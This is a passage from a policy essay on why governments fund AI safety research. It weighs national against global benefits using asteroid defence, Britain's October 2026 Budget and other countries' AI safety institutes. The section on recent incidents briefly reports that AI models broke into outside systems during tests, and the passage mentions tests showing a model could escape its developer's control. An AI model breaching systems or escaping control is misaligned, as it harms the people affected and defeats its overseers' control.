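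Chevalier makes a similar objection to the comparison with Covid-19. People who stayed at home reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own residents first. Much of what countries bought in the pandemic was therefore a home benefit, which makes it weaker evidence of what they would pay to prevent a catastrophe everywhere.

### Asteroid defence

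Asteroid defence is a closer comparison, because no country can protect only itself from an asteroid that threatens the whole planet. The United States has nevertheless paid for most of it. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects that are 140 metres across or larger, but at first gave it little money to do so. Chevalier dates serious work on deflection to 2015. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

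NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2m for planetary defence, including $266.3m for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300m (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). For the 2027 financial year, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 per cent (Dreier, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, 2026), but the House appropriations committee still wanted at least $283.7m for the telescope (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

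This support may fall. In its 2026 request, NASA expected planetary defence to cost $346.3m in 2027 but $81m in 2028, when most spending on the telescope would be over. A government may find it easier to pay for a single project with a launch date than for research with no obvious end.

Chevalier estimates how highly the United States values its residents' lives when it pays for asteroid defence. She puts the risk of an asteroid destroying all or much of the country's population at 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that American efforts have halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average. If those efforts cost $3bn in total, which is a high estimate, the government has paid about $0.75m per life, a tenth of the $7.5m in Jones's model.

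Her risk figure includes asteroids big enough to destroy a city, and she counts each one that hits the United States as if it killed the whole population. If those asteroids are left out, the cost is about $1.2m per life saved, which is still low.

She concludes that the United States is probably spending too little, but a low cost per life could also mean that the protection was a bargain. With a life valued at $7.5m, the national return was about 10, or 6 without the city-sized asteroids, so a self-interested United States had good reason to pay regardless of what other countries did. Whether it should now spend more depends on the return on the next dollar, which can't be inferred from the average. A country with a tenth of the American population and the same value of life would have had a return of 1 at best, so it would have had little reason to pay alone.

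Europe also contributes through its Hera mission, which launched in 2024 to study the asteroid that NASA hit and cost about $398m over several years. Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person as the United States, roughly in line with the lower European estimates of the value of life. She finds no meaningful spending by other countries. This fits the prediction that states with small shares of a global benefit leave those with large shares to provide it, though some of these countries may lack a space programme capable of the work.

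Asteroid defence is better evidence about research budgets than about AI regulation, because deflecting an asteroid doesn't slow anyone's economy, while limits on AI development may. Chevalier worries that if rich countries restrain their own developers, other countries that badly want the economic gains may take more risks. An alignment method also helps only if developers adopt it. If the chance of adoption were 50 per cent, the large state's return on research in the four-programme example would fall from 8.0 to 4.0, before allowing for what others might fund.

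Jones considers spending one per cent of American GDP on AI safety justified in most of his scenarios. That is about $290bn a year, roughly a thousand times what the United States spends on asteroid defence. The country's willingness to pay the smaller sum for a global benefit doesn't show that it would pay the larger one.

### How states could make research worth funding

In the four-programme example, research returned 0.4 to the small state and 1.6 to the large one when others would probably have funded it anyway. The next table, again using invented figures, shows how these returns could change if states shared the cost or gave something extra to those who paid.

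| Arrangement for the research programme | National return, 1% share | National return, 4% share |
|---|---|---|
| The state pays the full £100m | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| A partner pays half | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| A partner pays half, but only if the state also pays | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| States with a quarter of the global benefit split the cost | 10 | 10 |
| The state pays £100m and gets tools worth £60m to it | 1.0 | 2.2 |
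| Cyber defence, for comparison | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With matched funding, a partner adds a pound for each pound the state spends. The state gets the same research for half the price, so its return doubles. For the large state, this moves research from last place to first, just ahead of cyber defence, but the small state still loses on it.

A match does more if the partner would otherwise spend the money on something else. Others are then less likely to fund the research without the state, so p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the third row of the table, and research becomes worthwhile even for the small state. If the partner would have funded the research anyway, the match only shifts the cost between payers.

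The partner therefore has to convince the state that it will withhold the money. This is hard for a large government that wants the research for its own sake, just as it is hard for a large ally to credibly threaten to withdraw its forces. A foundation that also funds malaria prevention might be easier to believe, because it has another good use for the money.

States can also split the cost in agreed proportions, as NATO members did for their shared infrastructure. Suppose a group of states receives a quarter of the global benefit, and each pays in proportion to what it gains. A state with a 1 per cent share pays £4m, and one with a 4 per cent share pays £16m. Both get a return of 10, so both rank research first.

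Shulman and Thornley give a similar example of a programme that costs $1tn and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth $646bn to the United States, so the United States would refuse to pay for it alone. If other countries paid $400bn, the United States could pay the remaining $600bn and still gain.

A state that expects the group to go ahead without it does even better by staying out. The agreement can discourage this by taking effect only when a certain number of states have signed. If every signature is necessary, a state with a 1 per cent share can't free-ride. It must either pay £4m for the research or accept a much smaller chance that anyone does it. But if one state refuses to sign, the others may drop the condition and pay slightly more each, and a government that foresees this may refuse.

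Reserved access, by contrast, gives contributors something that others don't get. They might receive software for testing models, private reports on models that companies are about to release, or time on a shared computing cluster. These are home benefits for each contributor, and they keep their value even if others would certainly have funded the research anyway. In the table, access worth £60m is just enough for the small state to break even. The large state would need access worth about £142m before it preferred research to cyber defence.

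Contributors can use a benefit to persuade a state to pay only if they can withhold it from states that don't. They can refuse to send a test report to a ministry that hasn't contributed, but they can't stop that ministry's country from benefiting from a lower risk of worldwide catastrophe.

Contributors also endanger themselves if they withhold a method for containing AI agents from a country that hosts a careless developer. They do better to publish such methods and reserve things that mainly help the user, such as staff who set up the tests, places for visiting researchers or a say in which projects get money.

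Whether contributors should see test results first depends on what the tests find. Early warning of a flaw in hospital software is valuable to contributors, but it leaves hospitals elsewhere exposed for longer, so contributors have to weigh the money that early access brings in against the harm it may allow. If a test shows that a model can escape its developer's control, delay could hurt contributors as much as anyone, so they should immediately tell whoever can stop the model.

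## What have governments funded so far?

Governments don't publish how much their AI safety programmes benefit their own countries, but their budgets show which programmes they pay for. Budget figures are easy to misread because a figure may be a minister's plan, a sum a legislature has voted or money a department has already spent, and it may cover one year or several.

### Britain's October 2026 Budget

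On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British chancellor John Healey announced four sums totalling £415m for protection against AI risks. The table uses the descriptions in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Item | Amount | What it pays for | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A £100m laboratory, plus £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures | British residents |
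| AI Security Institute | £120m | Model testing, research and technical standards | British residents and other countries |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for security flaws in infrastructure and the wider economy | British residents |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British innovators | British residents |

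Three of the four items mainly benefit Britain. Together they receive £295m, or 71 per cent of the money. The other £120m goes to the AI Security Institute, whose work has both home and global benefits. No item pays for a purely global benefit. The institute can spend some of its money on alignment research, but the Treasury did not announce a separate sum for that research.

All four sums are plans for new spending. The Treasury said another new body, the AI Economics Institute, would receive £23m over three years, but it gave no period for the four security items. The £120m therefore can't be compared with the AI Security Institute's annual budget of about £66m.

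OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models. That is twice the government's contribution, but it isn't public spending, and the credits may cost the companies much less than their face value.

### How the split depends on sharing

The biosecurity laboratory could belong in either category. According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, it will be an independent non-profit that works with British bodies for health security, animal and plant health, and defence science. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "a major new global institution". Much of its benefit will be global if it warns other governments about outbreaks and publishes its detection methods, but most will stay at home if it gives its findings mainly to British agencies. It will have good reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed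 account of what its surveillance misses would help an attacker.

The same is true of the NERV Centre. A wrong setting on a hospital server matters only to that hospital, but the centre will produce a global benefit whenever it finds a flaw like the PHP ones, in software that hospitals use everywhere, and tells the developer.

The Budget also included money beyond the four items. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports £24m for cyber security in public services such as hospitals, schools and local authorities, and £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Professional Security (2026), a trade publication, gives a total of £154m for cyber defences, which matches the combined funding for the Cyber Shield, the NERV Centre and the £24m item. It lists the £40m unit separately.

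It is less clear whether the £40m is also separate from the AI Security Institute's £120m. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, techUK, leaves the unit out of its breakdown of the security money. The unit's benefits are also hard to classify, because its work could range from removing a rogue agent from a council's network, which would help residents, to helping stop one that is spreading worldwide, which would help everyone.

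| Assumption | Total | Mainly home | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Treasury's four items | £415m | 71% | 29% |
| The biosecurity laboratory shares its findings abroad | £415m | 47% | 53% |
| The laboratory and the NERV Centre both share their findings | £415m | 30% | 70% |
| Add the £24m and a separate £40m unit that mainly protects Britain | £479m | 75% | 25% |
| The same, but the unit also protects other countries | £479m | 67% | 33% |
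| Add the £24m, with the £40m unit taken from the institute's £120m and mainly protecting Britain | £439m | 82% | 18% |

The home-facing proportion could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 82 per cent, depending mostly on what the new bodies share with other countries. But sharing matters more to those countries than to the government's decision to pay. A government that counted only British gains might fund the laboratory to protect British residents, then share the findings because doing so costs little.

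### Earlier British commitments

A single Budget shows only what a government added that year. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the UK government promised the AI Security Institute £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Government Cyber Action Plan is backed by over £210m, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. In 2026 the government announced another £90m for cyber defence, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

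These sums may cover different years, and a new announcement can include money from an old one, so adding them up would be misleading. Still, the institute's £240m is larger than any single item in the October package. Britain's spending looks more focused on protection at home in the Budget alone than it does over a longer period.

### The United States and three smaller countries

The closest American equivalent to Britain's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10m on it. A 2024 Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the institute a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would only have authorised the institute's work, and Congress would still have had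 to fund it through a separate spending law.

Congress gave far more to CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure and civilian government networks. Its 2024 budget was about $2.9bn, nearly 300 times the limit for the AI institute. Most of that money has nothing to do with AI, so the ratio greatly overstates any American preference for domestic protection against AI risks. The United States has also paid for research that helps other countries. In 2023 its National Science Foundation, working with Open Philanthropy, awarded $10.9m for research on safe AI systems.

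Several smaller countries have also created institutes. The table lists what each government promised, but the sums are in different currencies and cover different periods, so they don't show which government is most generous.

| Country | Body | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to US$10m | Voted for the 2024 financial year |
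| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Announced in the 2024 budget |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI safety institute in 2024 | S$50m | Committed in 2022 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Announced in 2025 |

Like Britain's institute, all four bodies can produce both home and global benefits.

The three smaller countries' spending is hard to explain by their share of the global benefit alone. Canada has about 0.5 per cent of the world's population and Singapore less than 0.1 per cent. In the earlier example of alignment research that costs £100m and is worth £20bn to the world, Canada would get back about £1 for each pound it spent if nobody else were going to pay, and Singapore about 15p. If these governments count only their own residents' gains, they must expect substantial home benefit from their institutes, or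 believe that safety work has a much larger global benefit than the example assumes.

### Does self-interest explain these budgets?

The October Budget looks roughly like what a self-interested state would choose. In the four-programme example, a state of about Britain's size ranked cyber defence first, and ranked alignment research last if others would probably fund it. Britain put most of its new money into cyber defence and biosecurity, and announced no separate sum for alignment.

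But an impartial government could have produced a similar budget. Suppose it had £415m and put alignment research first, but found only £50m worth of good alignment projects. If it spent the rest on domestic resilience, home protection would get 88 per cent of the budget, a larger share than in Britain's four items. Cyber defence can absorb a lot of money because a country has thousands of hospitals, schools and power stations to protect. Budget shares therefore don't show which programme a government ranks first. A better guide is how it spends an extra pound when both kinds of programme could use it.

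Budgets also leave out most of the cost of regulation, because companies bear it. In October 2026, British ministers were considering modest changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services. Such a rule would mainly help Britain protect its own infrastructure, so this part of its policy is also closer to home protection than to control of developers.

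Britain and the United States fit the prediction much less well. Under Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, the larger country should pay more. The United States has about five times as many residents, but the British institute's annual budget of about £66m (roughly $89m) is nearly nine times the American limit for 2024. The two figures are for different years, and the American one leaves out research grants and any secret testing by intelligence agencies.

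One possible reason is that American companies already pay for much of the world's alignment research. A government that expects them to continue has less reason to spend its own money. That would still be free-riding, but on companies instead of other states. However, Britain could reason the same way, because it also has access to the companies' published research.

Britain may also be buying access and influence, which a foreign government can take away. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). Narayan said that Britain had since worked with the White House to keep its pre-release access. By 12 October the institute was again testing models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according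 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

Early access is a home benefit. A skilled testing team makes American companies more willing to grant it, but Britain cannot secure it with money alone.

### Recent incidents

The timing of the October package suggests a simpler explanation, that governments pay for protection just after something goes wrong. The Straits Times reported the package alongside the PHP flaws, the break-in at the Australian health portal and other incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

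The PHP flaws probably had little effect on the size of the package. Ministers announced it three days after PHP's developers released the fixes, and a government can rarely design four programmes that quickly. Some of the thinking was much older. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in May 2026 that the agency had already developed the blueprint for a national cyber defence based on AI agents. The AI Security Institute received its £240m a year before the Hugging Face attack.

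The National Agentic Security Unit is easier to connect with recent events. After several models broke into outside systems during tests, Narayan said on 12 October that government bodies would work together on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The Budget funded a unit for that purpose 16 days later.

Incidents can explain when a government spends but not what it spends on. The agents' break-ins happened because developers failed to control their own models, and better containment or alignment could have prevented them. Britain responded mainly with measures to detect and survive such attacks at home. A self-interested state would tend to respond that way, but so would a government that wanted quick, visible results. Officials already know how to look for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that government staff used AI at internal events to find more than 400 flaws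 in public-sector systems, and that a monitoring service helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

### What ministries do and whom they can fund

The division of work between ministries could also skew spending toward home benefits. A health ministry asks for money to track disease in its own country, and a cyber agency asks for money to defend its own networks. No ministry is responsible for protecting the whole world from AI, so a finance minister who approved half of every request would still fund mostly home protection.

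But this explanation isn't completely separate from self-interest, because governments create ministries to serve their own residents. The two explanations differ mainly over what happens when remits change. If remits matter in themselves, moving AI safety from a security ministry to a science ministry should change what a country funds, even though its share of the benefits stays the same. The Alignment Project's funding fits this idea to some extent, since Britain ran the fund through an institute in its science ministry and Canada contributed through a research institute.

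A shortage of researchers is a more practical explanation. If only a few hundred people can do useful alignment work, a government can't spend hundreds of millions of pounds on it quickly, however much it cares about other countries. Extra money might just raise salaries or pay for weaker projects.

The Alignment Project's first round suggests that Britain had not run out of alignment researchers worth funding. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. If the fund's £27m was divided among those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. At that rate, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18m more, which is less than the £24m the October Budget gave to cyber security in public services. Some of the 41 may not have deserved a grant, since the institute may have found serious weaknesses in them after shortlisting. A shortage of researchers could explain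 why no government has proposed £1bn for alignment research, but it probably doesn't explain why Britain stopped at £27m.

### What voters reward

Politicians may also fund what wins votes, even when something else would benefit residents more. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

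This underspending is a problem for any theory that treats a state as one careful buyer. Almost all the benefit of flood defences in Louisiana goes to Americans, so free-riding by other countries can't explain why the United States spends too little on them. A state that ranked programmes by national return would put a programme returning $15 per dollar near the top. If governments neglect such programmes because voters never see the harm prevented, they may neglect alignment research for the same reason.

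But voter rewards don't explain the October Budget well. Most of the money pays for preparedness, including disease surveillance and the search for software flaws. If ministers wanted only the votes that Healy and Malhotra measured, they would save the money and compensate people after an attack. Ministers may believe that British voters in 2026 will reward preparation because AI incidents have been in the news. They may also fear being blamed if an attack succeeds after officials publicly warned of one.

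The study covers American presidents and natural disasters, so it doesn't show how British voters respond to cyber defence. It also relies on past spending, which governments did not distribute at random. A president might send more relief to places where his party was already gaining support, and even careful statistical controls may not fully correct for this. The study is most useful here as evidence that a government can underfund prevention even when nearly all of the benefit stays at home.

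### Why did Britain fund open alignment research?

The Alignment Project does not fit the simple prediction well. A country with about 1 per cent of the world's population started a fund for research that mostly helps other countries, instead of waiting for the United States to do it.

Britain's decision makes more sense if the government didn't expect anyone else to pay, and philanthropic funding for alignment was indeed small in 2025. In the four-programme example, research that nobody else would fund was worthwhile even for the small state. A self-interested British government could therefore have paid for it, but only if it believed £100m of research was worth about £20bn to the world. Few finance ministries would accept that figure without strong evidence.

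The home benefits that British ministers expected, such as jobs, may also have influenced their decision to fund AI safety. techUK, which had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute, says the institute gives Britain technical expertise and influence abroad. These benefits may be real, but Britain did not reserve its grants for British researchers, as a government that mainly wanted jobs would have done.

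Relying on home benefits to explain every exception is risky, because almost any international programme brings its host some prestige or useful contacts. If we can always add enough of these to make the national return exceed 1, no budget could count against the self-interest prediction. To test it fairly, we would have to estimate a programme's home benefits before finding out whether a government had funded it.

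Perhaps the officials who designed the fund cared about people in other countries, or about reducing the risk of catastrophe wherever it might start. The sum was small enough for a few committed people to get it approved without a full Treasury debate about how much the country would benefit.

### Data that would separate the explanations

These explanations predict different changes in spending, so yearly figures from many countries would be more useful than one Budget.

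| Explanation | What budgets should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Countries with larger shares of the global benefit spend more on alignment, and cut back when others spend more |
| Recent incidents | Spending rises after an incident and falls as attention fades |
| Ministries' remits | Priorities change when responsibility for AI safety moves to another ministry |
| Few researchers | Alignment funds have money left over, or extra money pays for clearly worse projects |
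| Voters' rewards | Relief after attacks grows more than preparation, especially before elections |

To show what they have funded, governments would have to report what they spent each year on alignment, testing, laboratory security and domestic resilience, instead of announcing one total for AI security. Records of the funding requests that finance ministries rejected would help even more. If the Treasury turned down a strong alignment proposal and approved a weaker cyber project, a shortage of researchers could not explain that decision. Reviewers' scores for the 41 shortlisted projects that received no money would show how good the projects next in line for funding were.

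If the United States doubled its spending on alignment and Britain then cut its own by a similar amount, with no change in the supply of researchers, that would be strong evidence of free-riding. If Britain instead spent more, it might be competing for influence, or the two countries' research might be complementary.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham says he wants to use it to discuss how to harness AI for good (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models. A joint testing budget would show how much each government will pay when others promise to pay too.

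The same article reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. If an attack happens, British spending on cyber defence will almost certainly rise, so changes in alignment funding would be better evidence of the government's motives.
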